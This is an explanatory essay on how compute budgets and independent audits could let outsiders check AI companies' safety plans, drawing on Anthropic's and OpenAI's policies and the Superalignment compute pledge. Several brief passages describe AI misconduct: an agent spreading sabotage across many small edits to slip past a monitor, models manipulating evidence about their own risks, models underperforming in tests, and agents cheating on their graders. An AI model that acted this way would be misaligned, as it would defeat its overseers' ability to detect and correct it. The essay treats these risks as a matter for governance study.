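# Verifiable compute budgets and third-party audits as checks on AI companies' safety plans

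## What outsiders would need to check about a safety plan

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish plans for keeping those models under control. The dangers include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the company that runs it. Nearly all the work behind the plans happens inside the companies, on confidential systems, so governments, customers and the public mostly know only what the companies choose to publish. Researchers have proposed two ways to give outsiders firmer evidence. With a verifiable compute budget, a company states how it divides its compute (the processing capacity it uses to train, study and run AI models), and an outsider can check this division against evidence. In a third-party audit, an independent body uses non-public information to check the company's claims and practices.

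### Frameworks, research plans and safety cases

A safety plan is a developer's account of how it will keep its current and future models from causing severe harm. The most familiar kind is the safety framework, a published company policy that ties levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

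A company may also plan to have AI systems do part of the safety work. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, involves much coding and testing, and a model that can do those jobs might help make its successors safe. In a February post, for example, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted a way to attack its own systems, probably a heavily automated one, that would outdo the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It also wanted AI to search the records of its development work for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

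Checking a safety plan can become circular if AI systems help produce the evidence about their own risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a possible stage at which models do much of the research behind risk assessments and may also be good at deception. It recommends that developers who reach that stage consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

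A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a framework, which sets rules in advance, it concerns a particular system and has to persuade a reader. The closest thing to a safety case in Anthropic's earlier policy was the "affirmative case", which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, with evidence on the model's capabilities, alignment and monitoring.

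On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy and, as Williams and Freund point out, dropped the commitment to produce an affirmative case.

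### Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, under which it would apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025.

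In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged that if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not yet provide it, the company would pause training of any model at least as capable until it could. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

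Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the company's pause pledge. Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question.

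Much of what Anthropic's old policy required of the company alone is now a recommendation to the whole industry. In place of those requirements, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and the company cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

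Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to stop hurts a company's reputation more than publishing a worrying report and carrying on.

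Anyone checking a plan has to specify which version they are checking. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but in April and again in July the company revised its threshold for automated AI research, which determines when a Risk Report must have an outside review.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. The main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack,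 and AI self-improvement. According to *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the process and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI might adjust the requirements in its Preparedness Framework if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the second version, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. This omission became relevant on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person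 guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A company that asks the public to rely on its safety plan is making three claims at once:

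1. The spending claim: it used the resources it said it would use.
2. The conduct claim: it did what the plan says.
3. The effectiveness claim: the plan, carried out as written, would prevent the harm.

Suppose a company promises to spend 50 million GPU-hours building a monitor, a program that reads the work of its coding agents and flags sabotage. Its plan forbids releasing a new agent until the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that staff have planted in test code. The company spends the promised GPU-hours, the monitor catches 97 of the 100, and the company releases the agent. An inspector with full access to the accounts and test results would confirm that the company spent what it promised and followed its release rule.

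Suppose a company tests the monitor on its AI agent by having staff plant sabotage, and they put each act in a single obvious place. An agent that set out to do damage would spread the change over thirty harmless-looking edits, and the monitor would miss it because it reads edits one at a time. The plan does not work, but nothing in the compute records or the release checklist would reveal that. To find the flaw, somebody would have to attack the monitor in a way the staff had not tried.

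Anthropic's first Roadmap provides a real example of the same gap, with much less at stake. One of its goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The launch met the goal as written, but it will take longer to find out whether the research produces the security Anthropic hopes for.

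A company can also break its own safety rules without making anyone less safe. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported several lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The delay was little more than a failure to follow the policy, but the missing techniques also affect whether the policy works, because a model that underperforms in testing may look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and outsiders had only its account to rely on.

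Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept to the main procedural commitments in its safety policy. Under the current policy, that review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would support the claim that the company followed its procedures without showing whether they were effective.

### Counting compute

The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processing unit (the type of chip that does most AI work) running for one hour. Eight chips running for a day make 192 GPU-hours. A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so hours on different chips need weighting before anyone adds them up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used model, based on their peak speed, though chips in practice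 may fall short of it.

The three main uses of a developer's compute are training, experiments and serving customers. Training produces the model itself, in long runs that can occupy many thousands of chips at once. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers try new methods, test half-finished models or study how a model behaves. Much safety research consists of such experiments. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Much of the same hardware can do all three jobs, so outsiders who know only a company's total compute can learn little about how it divides its chips.

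Safeguards use compute too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute quite well. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Running continuously, that many chips would provide close to 15 billion GPU-hours a year.

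Spending provides a second way to estimate the figure. Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 8 billion GPU-hours, or about 910,000 chips running all year, which is plausible for a fleet that grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million chips during the year. Neither calculation shows how many of those hours went to safety research. A verifiable compute budget would have to include that split. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety research in 2023 without giving outsiders a way to see it.

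Researchers' effort is much harder to count than compute. Chips are bought or rented, they draw power, and the software that assigns jobs to them can log what ran where and for how long. Researchers' work leaves no such record, and the same person may improve a training method one day and look for its dangers the next, or do both in one meeting.

Headcounts are an imperfect check on a safety plan because they depend on which employees a company includes. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security and "security-adjacent" tasks, a share that could depend heavily on who counts as adjacent. Compute has a different weakness, because a GPU-hour spent on a badly designed experiment counts as much as one that uncovers a serious flaw.

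### What published reports leave open

Companies already publish a good deal, and Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose more than most. They cover some models that the company uses only internally and explain its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund welcome this but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

That discretion extends to outside review, which is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is also "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) decides whether the redactions are significant. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review on its own initiative.

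Outsiders may be unable to check even simple facts, such as whether a company still has a team for assessing catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reader without access to the company's staff records has no good way to choose between the two accounts.

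More disclosure would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents also rarely give a test's exact conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper proposes an approach long used in other industries, where companies show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms, and outsiders rely on the conclusions without seeing the material.

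An audit of this kind can help check all three claims, though not equally well. An auditor can read internal records and interview staff to learn whether the company held back a release when its rules required it. To assess effectiveness, the auditor can examine the company's reasoning and run independent tests, but the result is a judgment and only as good as the tests. Some auditors see only a few documents, while others are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company much as employees would. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to mark how much confidence a given audit supports.

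A compute budget covers only spending, but outsiders can compare its figures from one quarter to the next and check them against evidence such as power use or invoices, relying much less on anyone's opinion of the company. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the information that auditors should receive. For example, if a plan calls for monthly sabotage tests and the records show no compute for testing in March, an auditor can ask the company about that month.

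## Reserving a share of compute for safety research

An auditor can check a company's compute records against its promise only if the company promised a specific amount. One way a company can make such a promise is to create a reserved compute pool, which sets aside compute for safety research before other teams can claim it.

The main purpose of reserving a pool of compute is to protect safety work from competing demands. Teams at an AI company share the same chips, and a new product or a bigger training run usually has a deadline and a visible benefit. A safety experiment may take a year to produce anything, and if it prevents a disaster, nobody sees the benefit. Managers who reallocate the chips every quarter can therefore find a decent reason to postpone safety work each time. A pool sets the share for safety research in advance and gives outsiders a number to check.

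The company can reserve the pool for its own staff or open it to outside researchers. Staff can experiment on unreleased models and on the training process, but their managers choose the topics and decide what to publish. Outside researchers can pick questions the company would rather avoid and test its safeguards independently, but they need access to its models as well as compute. Without that access, a university group with 100,000 GPU-hours can study only the models that other developers have released openly.

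A compute pool for outside researchers is easier to check than one for a company's own staff, because the outside researchers can count the GPU-hours they receive. Outsiders can check a staff pool only through the company's own records or employees willing to talk to reporters.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023, when it was starting a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years, and in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) it promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

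The plan needed a lot of compute because OpenAI meant to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a vast scale. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

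In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and the team's share was far less than 20 percent. Researchers could request extra GPU capacity, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

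OpenAI seems not to have set aside the promised compute in its internal budget. The team still had to ask for chips and needed someone senior to argue for it. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence to do this. He stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023, when he voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, while one said it had existed from the start.

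Kahn's sources were anonymous and may well have had a grievance, since their team had just been disbanded. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI published in April 2026 found that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

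OpenAI maintains that it kept its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research. In a US Senate letter (2024), five senators asked whether the company would honour that commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI added that it had always intended the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this on 1 August 2024, promising at least 20 percent "to safety efforts across the entire company", in a post carried by NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

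Those appear to be OpenAI's latest widely reported statements on the pledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since reported that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. This increase in researchers' time does not show what share of the company's compute they had.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's reply. The company wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the Superalignment team had no claim to the whole 20 percent. But OpenAI committed the compute to aligning superintelligent systems, and it described its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is a broader category that would include that product work too.

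If OpenAI had given 2 percent of its compute to Superalignment, 3 percent to other research on superintelligence and 15 percent to making current products safer, it would have met the pledge as Altman described it in 2024 but delivered only a quarter of what it promised in 2023. Kahn's sources and OpenAI could therefore both be telling the truth, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are without a breakdown of the company's safety compute.

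### How the wording changes the amount

The two sides also had not agreed on how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year at first, followed by most of the compute in the fourth year.

Reporters also had trouble with the wording. In 2023 the South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include compute the company had yet to buy. A year later, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described it as at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, omitting the phrase "secured to date".

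Even that phrase has two plausible meanings. Suppose a company has rented 10,000 chips for four years. If it counts one year's use of them, which is 87.6 million GPU-hours, a fifth of that would keep 500 chips running for the four years. If it counts the whole contract, a fifth would keep 2,000 chips running over the same period.

The gap between a fixed amount and a fixed share widens as the company grows. The table below uses illustrative numbers for a company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples that every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew even faster in 2025, more than quadrupling. The one-off pool is 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years. The yearly pool is 20 units every year, and the growing pool is 20 percent of the company's compute each year.

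| Year | Total compute | One-off pool | Yearly pool | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.56%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.19%) | 20 (0.74%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

The growing pool is 40 times as large as the one-off pool, but a company could advertise either as "20 percent of our compute". OpenAI's original wording covered only compute the company had already secured, not later purchases, so it could fit either the one-off pool or the yearly pool.

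The company could also delay using most of the one-off pool. If it released 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, safety research would get 1 percent of the first year's compute, 0.33 percent of the second, 0.11 percent of the third and 0.63 percent of the fourth. A company on this schedule could report a first-year share similar to the *New Yorker*'s figure of 1 to 2 percent and still be on course to meet a 20 percent pledge, even though that figure looks like an obvious breach.

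OpenAI might have had a good reason to wait, since its plan called for the most compute after it had built the automated researcher. But a company that intends to spend late should publish its schedule at the start. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, three years after the team was disbanded. Until then, a reader who knows only the headline percentage cannot tell whether the company started slowly or broke its promise.

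### What a checkable pledge must state

A pledge that avoided these problems might read as follows. In each quarter of 2027, the company will reserve at least 10 percent of all the compute it uses, measured in H100-equivalent GPU-hours, for research on controlling future models. Any member of the alignment staff may apply to use it. Only a named director outside the research and product teams may refuse an application, and the director must give written reasons. The company will report unused hours separately and carry them over for two quarters.

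The pledge has to define safety research narrowly enough to exclude compute used for ordinary operations. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such use that a company might be tempted to include. If a job takes 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of the 120 units, or about 17 percent. A company that monitored all its work this way and counted the monitoring as safety research would nearly meet a 20 percent pledge without running any new experiments.

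The definition also has to cover the AI coding agents that safety researchers use, because they could account for a good part of a safety team's compute. OpenAI reported that its median researcher's use in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at customer prices, and that use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000 a day.

The denominator of the safety share might be all the company's compute or only what it uses for research, and it might be fixed on one date or change every quarter. If the denominator falls, the share can mislead readers. Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training in August. If a company uses 15 of its 100 units for safety, then stops 30 units of other training and leaves those chips idle, the safety share of the compute in use rises from 15 to 21 percent, even though the safety team has no more compute than before. Publishing the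 number of GPU-hours next to the percentage would make that obvious.

The measurement period should be short. An annual average can hide six months in which safety researchers had almost no compute, and OpenAI already reviewed its budget every quarter.

The pledge also has to state how it weights chips of different speeds, which matters most when the safety team gets old hardware. If 2 of a company's 100 chips go to the safety team and each does a third as much work as each of the other 98, the team has 2 percent of the chips but only about 0.7 percent of the computing power. Even a weighted figure can overstate what the safety team can do, since an older chip may have too little memory for experiments on the largest models.

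At OpenAI, the executives who refused the safety team's requests for compute were also responsible for the company's other research and technology. Reserving a pool for a safety team adds little if the same people can still refuse its requests. The pledge should therefore name the people who may draw on the pool and the person who can refuse them. It should also require a record of refusals. Without one, an auditor who finds that the team used very little compute cannot tell whether it never asked for more or was repeatedly refused.

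The company also has to specify in its pledge what happens to unused compute. It could let the hours expire, carry them over or lend the chips to other teams. Lending is reasonable if safety researchers can get the chips back quickly and the company does not count the lent hours as safety work.

### Proposals for a fixed share

Some researchers have asked for a larger commitment than OpenAI's. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and others, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper based this share on a judgment that safety deserves funding comparable to that for capabilities research, not on an estimate of what the work would cost.

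A group of AI scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Government funding would support researchers outside the companies, whereas a company could meet its target by spending only on its own staff.

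A third of a company's research compute can be less than a fifth of its total compute. Research budgets leave out the compute used to serve customers, and OpenAI's pledge of a fifth made no such exclusion. If a company uses half its compute for research and half for customers, a third of the research compute is only about 17 percent of the total. Research would have to take more than 60 percent of all compute for a third of it to exceed a fifth of the total.

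A research budget also includes salaries. A company that spends $600 million on research compute and $300 million on research staff could devote one third of the total to safety by spending $200 million on salaries and $100 million on compute. Safety researchers would then receive two thirds of the research payroll but only a sixth of the research compute. That might suit a team that mostly writes threat models or reviews code, but a team that needs to train its own models could run short of compute.

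A compute target can create the opposite problem by giving a small team more chips than it can use. Setting minimums for both compute and staff would prevent the worst of either problem, but it would make the rule more complicated.

### Whether a quota rewards waste

The main objection to fixed shares is that a company may reserve more compute than its safety researchers can use well. If it has promised to use 20 units on safety and its researchers have good ideas for only 12, they can use up the other 8 in December by repeating an experiment at a needlessly large scale. Outsiders would see that the company had kept its promise, but the 8 units could have gone to something useful, perhaps including safety work that the pledge didn't cover.

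This problem gets worse as a company grows, because it can add chips much faster than it can find and train good researchers. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be 340,000, or 13,600 per person for a team the size of Superalignment.

Researchers also sometimes want access to AI agents more than they want additional chips. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. A quota that covered only compute for experiments might leave a safety team with spare chips and too little access to agents.

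However, a floor can protect work that managers would otherwise cut, and the history of Superalignment suggests that this danger is real. According to Kahn's sources, the team repeatedly asked for more compute while it had far less than 20 percent. It published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had stymied its more ambitious ideas. This shows that the team was far from having more chips than it could use, though it doesn't prove that more compute would have led to important discoveries.

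AI agents may also change how much compute a small team can use well. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents can use far more chips than one who writes every experiment by hand, but can also waste far more compute, since somebody still has to check the results.

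Much of the objection goes away if the company promises to keep compute available for safety research rather than to use it. In the example with 20 units, the company would report 20 reserved, 12 used and 8 lent to other teams. Nobody would need to invent work in December. The company would lose little computing capacity because the lent chips would still be in use, though a borrowing team might have to interrupt a training run and resume it later from a saved copy.

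A company could still undermine such a pool by keeping it underused. It might hire too few safety researchers, or require a ten-page application for every experiment, and then cite the unused hours as evidence that the pool was too big. To detect this, outsiders would need to see the size of the team and the record of requests as well as the hours used.

The right minimum share is hard to know in advance. A company could start at 5 percent of its compute and agree to raise it whenever safety researchers had used nearly all of their share for two quarters in a row. That would give the researchers a reason to waste compute, so someone outside the team would have to read a sample of the experiments and judge whether they had been worth running.

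## Deciding which compute counts as safety work

Measuring the share of compute a company uses for safety requires sorting its computing jobs by purpose. Some are easy to classify. An experiment that tests whether a model lies to its supervisors is safety research, and a run that trains the next model to write better code is capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. But a good deal of work serves both purposes, and a company can change its safety share a lot by reclassifying it.

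### Anthropic's count for one week in July

Anthropic published a count of this kind on 17 September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research driven by AI agents. Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

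If the agents' research was part of the larger total, agents can have driven at most half of the research compute. If they drove half, their 12 percent safety share would account for the whole 6 percent, leaving nothing for safety work led by people. If they drove a fifth, they would have contributed 2.4 of the 6 points, and the rest of the research compute would have had a safety share of 4.5 percent. Large training runs may explain some of the gap, since they use a lot of compute and mostly serve capabilities.

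Anthropic called its figures conservative because, as Soni reported for Reuters, the company counted compute as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. That rule doesn't cover work that advances one more than the other. If a project is seven parts safety and three parts capabilities, and the company counts all of it as safety, then some of the 6 percent also made models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for disclosing and auditing companies' compute, Dean and Larsen (2026) use a stricter rule that counts any compute that helps capabilities at all as capabilities compute. Under their rule, Anthropic's safety share would be the same or lower.

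Safeguard classifiers are programs that screen customers' requests and a model's answers for misuse. Infobae does not include them in its examples of safety work, and a percentage of research compute would not normally cover a program that runs on customers' traffic. Research on a better classifier could still count toward the 6 percent. Dean and Larsen list running classifiers on its own line, separate from research and from serving customers.

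Anthropic attached other caveats. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, so even a large safety programme may use a small share of a company's compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Companies also have no standard way to count safety compute. A rival that published 9 percent might be doing more safety work than Anthropic, or it might be counting more of its work as safety.

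A single week is also a small sample. It would exclude a large safety experiment that began on 21 July and a training run that ended on 12 July. Anthropic says it will publish the measures regularly, which will help, particularly if someone outside the company chooses the weeks.

Such percentages are easy to misread. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. But these are two separate figures, not a range, and they cover only research compute. Monitoring is also much narrower than safety research.

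### How much the mixed work matters

Suppose a company uses 200 units of compute in a month, 100 for research and 100 for serving customers. Its staff agree that 6 of the research units went to safety, 84 to capabilities, and 10 to projects that served both.

| Mixed work counted as safety | Safety units | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6% | 3% |
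| Half | 11 | 11% | 5.5% |
| All | 16 | 16% | 8% |

The company could report anything from 3 to 16 percent without changing how it used its chips. If it had promised to use 10 percent of its research compute for safety, it would break the promise under the first rule and keep it under the second.

Counting half of mixed compute as safety work gives managers a reason to label more work as mixed. If they cited a safety benefit to relabel 20 of the 84 capabilities units as mixed, the safety share would rise from 11 to 21 percent. Relabelling would not raise the share if no mixed compute counted as safety work.

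A company could also publish all three columns and let readers apply whichever rule they prefer. Readers would then notice if the mixed column suddenly grew.

### A definition of capabilities activities

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, sought to define capabilities work rather than safety work. Their definition was meant for pacing, the deliberate slowing of improvements in AI capabilities. A law or voluntary commitment would restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The definition therefore has to cover work that speeds up AI progress, but the work it excludes isn't necessarily safety work.

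They set three tests for a good definition:

1. A substantial cut in the compute spent on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
2. The cut should still have this effect if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it.
3. The definition should be fairly simple to apply. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it sorts an activity, even if they disagree about how much that activity really helps capabilities.

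A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, passes all three. Westover and Sheffield chose a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and lets outsiders keep their access to the models. Outside access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

Besides that outside access, the definition leaves "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" out of the capabilities total. In the ordinary sense of the word, testing one model for a tendency to sabotage code is narrow, while inventing a training method that makes every later model both more obedient and more useful is not. Redesigning a chat app's menus is also narrow, but improving the coding agent that the company's own researchers use is not, because it would speed up all their work. If reviewers find these exclusions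 too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest counting one or both as capabilities.

In doubtful cases they prefer to count work as capabilities, because they find it much more acceptable to include work that does not speed up AI progress than to miss work that does. Suppose a pacing agreement cuts the invented company's capabilities work from 84 units to 20, and the company passes off another 4 units as safety work. It then does a fifth more capabilities work than the agreement allows. If reviewers instead count 4 units of real safety work as capabilities, the company loses some useful research, but AI progress does not speed up.

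Overcounting most harms safety work that also improves models. Under a cap, that work competes for compute with ordinary capabilities research, and managers may well drop it first. A company might avoid the most promising way of making its model safe because it would also make the model more useful. This seems a real problem, though probably a smaller one than a cap that companies can escape by renaming projects. Westover and Sheffield do not claim to have a perfect metric, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for one.

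They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This saves reviewers from arguing over thousands of small jobs, but a small job can have large effects. A researcher might spend a day on eight chips testing an algorithm that later halves the compute needed for every training run, and the count would hardly change.

A safety budget needs its own definition of safety work. It can use Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities to exclude projects that mainly help capabilities, but it can't count all the remaining compute as safety work. In the invented company, for example, the 100 units that serve customers fall outside capabilities but aren't safety research either.

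### Work that is hard to sort

Anthropic reasonably counts interpretability as safety work in its figures, since someone who can see how a model reaches its answers may be able to catch it lying. But suppose a team finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a model is guessing. A monitor could use the pattern to warn people, or the training team could use it to penalise guesses, so that the next model is more accurate and sells better. The experiments are the same either way, and when the team ran them, nobody knew which use would follow. A company could classify the project by its initial purpose and restate the figure if the training team later adopts the result.

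In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a single training run can improve both safety and capabilities. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The first model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal over instructions for making poison, and also prefer code that works, the model learns both to refuse and to write better code.

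OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It is improving reward models to catch unsafe behaviour, training models to be more honest about what they have done, and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in the programs that grade their work. Training a coding agent not to cheat on its tests makes it safer and also makes it a better product.

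One way to divide a run like this is to count as safety work only the compute that the safety training adds. If the run would take 1,000 units without it and takes 1,050 with it, 50 units count as safety. Staff would have to estimate the 1,000, since nobody will pay for a second run just to measure the difference. A reviewer who prefers to overcount capabilities would count all 1,050 units as capabilities.

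How a company uses an evaluation's result is often a better guide to whether the evaluation counts as safety work than what the test covers. A company may test whether a model can break into a computer network because it needs to know what safeguards to apply. Its training team can also run the same test on ten versions of the model and keep the one with the highest score. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats repeated rounds of training and evaluation as an integral part of developing a model, but would let developers exempt tests for national security risks.

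AI agents that do research make it harder to sort safety compute from other compute. Soni reported that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so staff could not label each task by hand. An agent may also switch from a safety experiment to repairing software that every research team relies on. It uses compute both when it runs and when it starts jobs on other chips. If a safety agent uses 2 units itself and launches experiments that use 8, a company that recorded only the agent's own use would report 2 units of safety work instead of 10.

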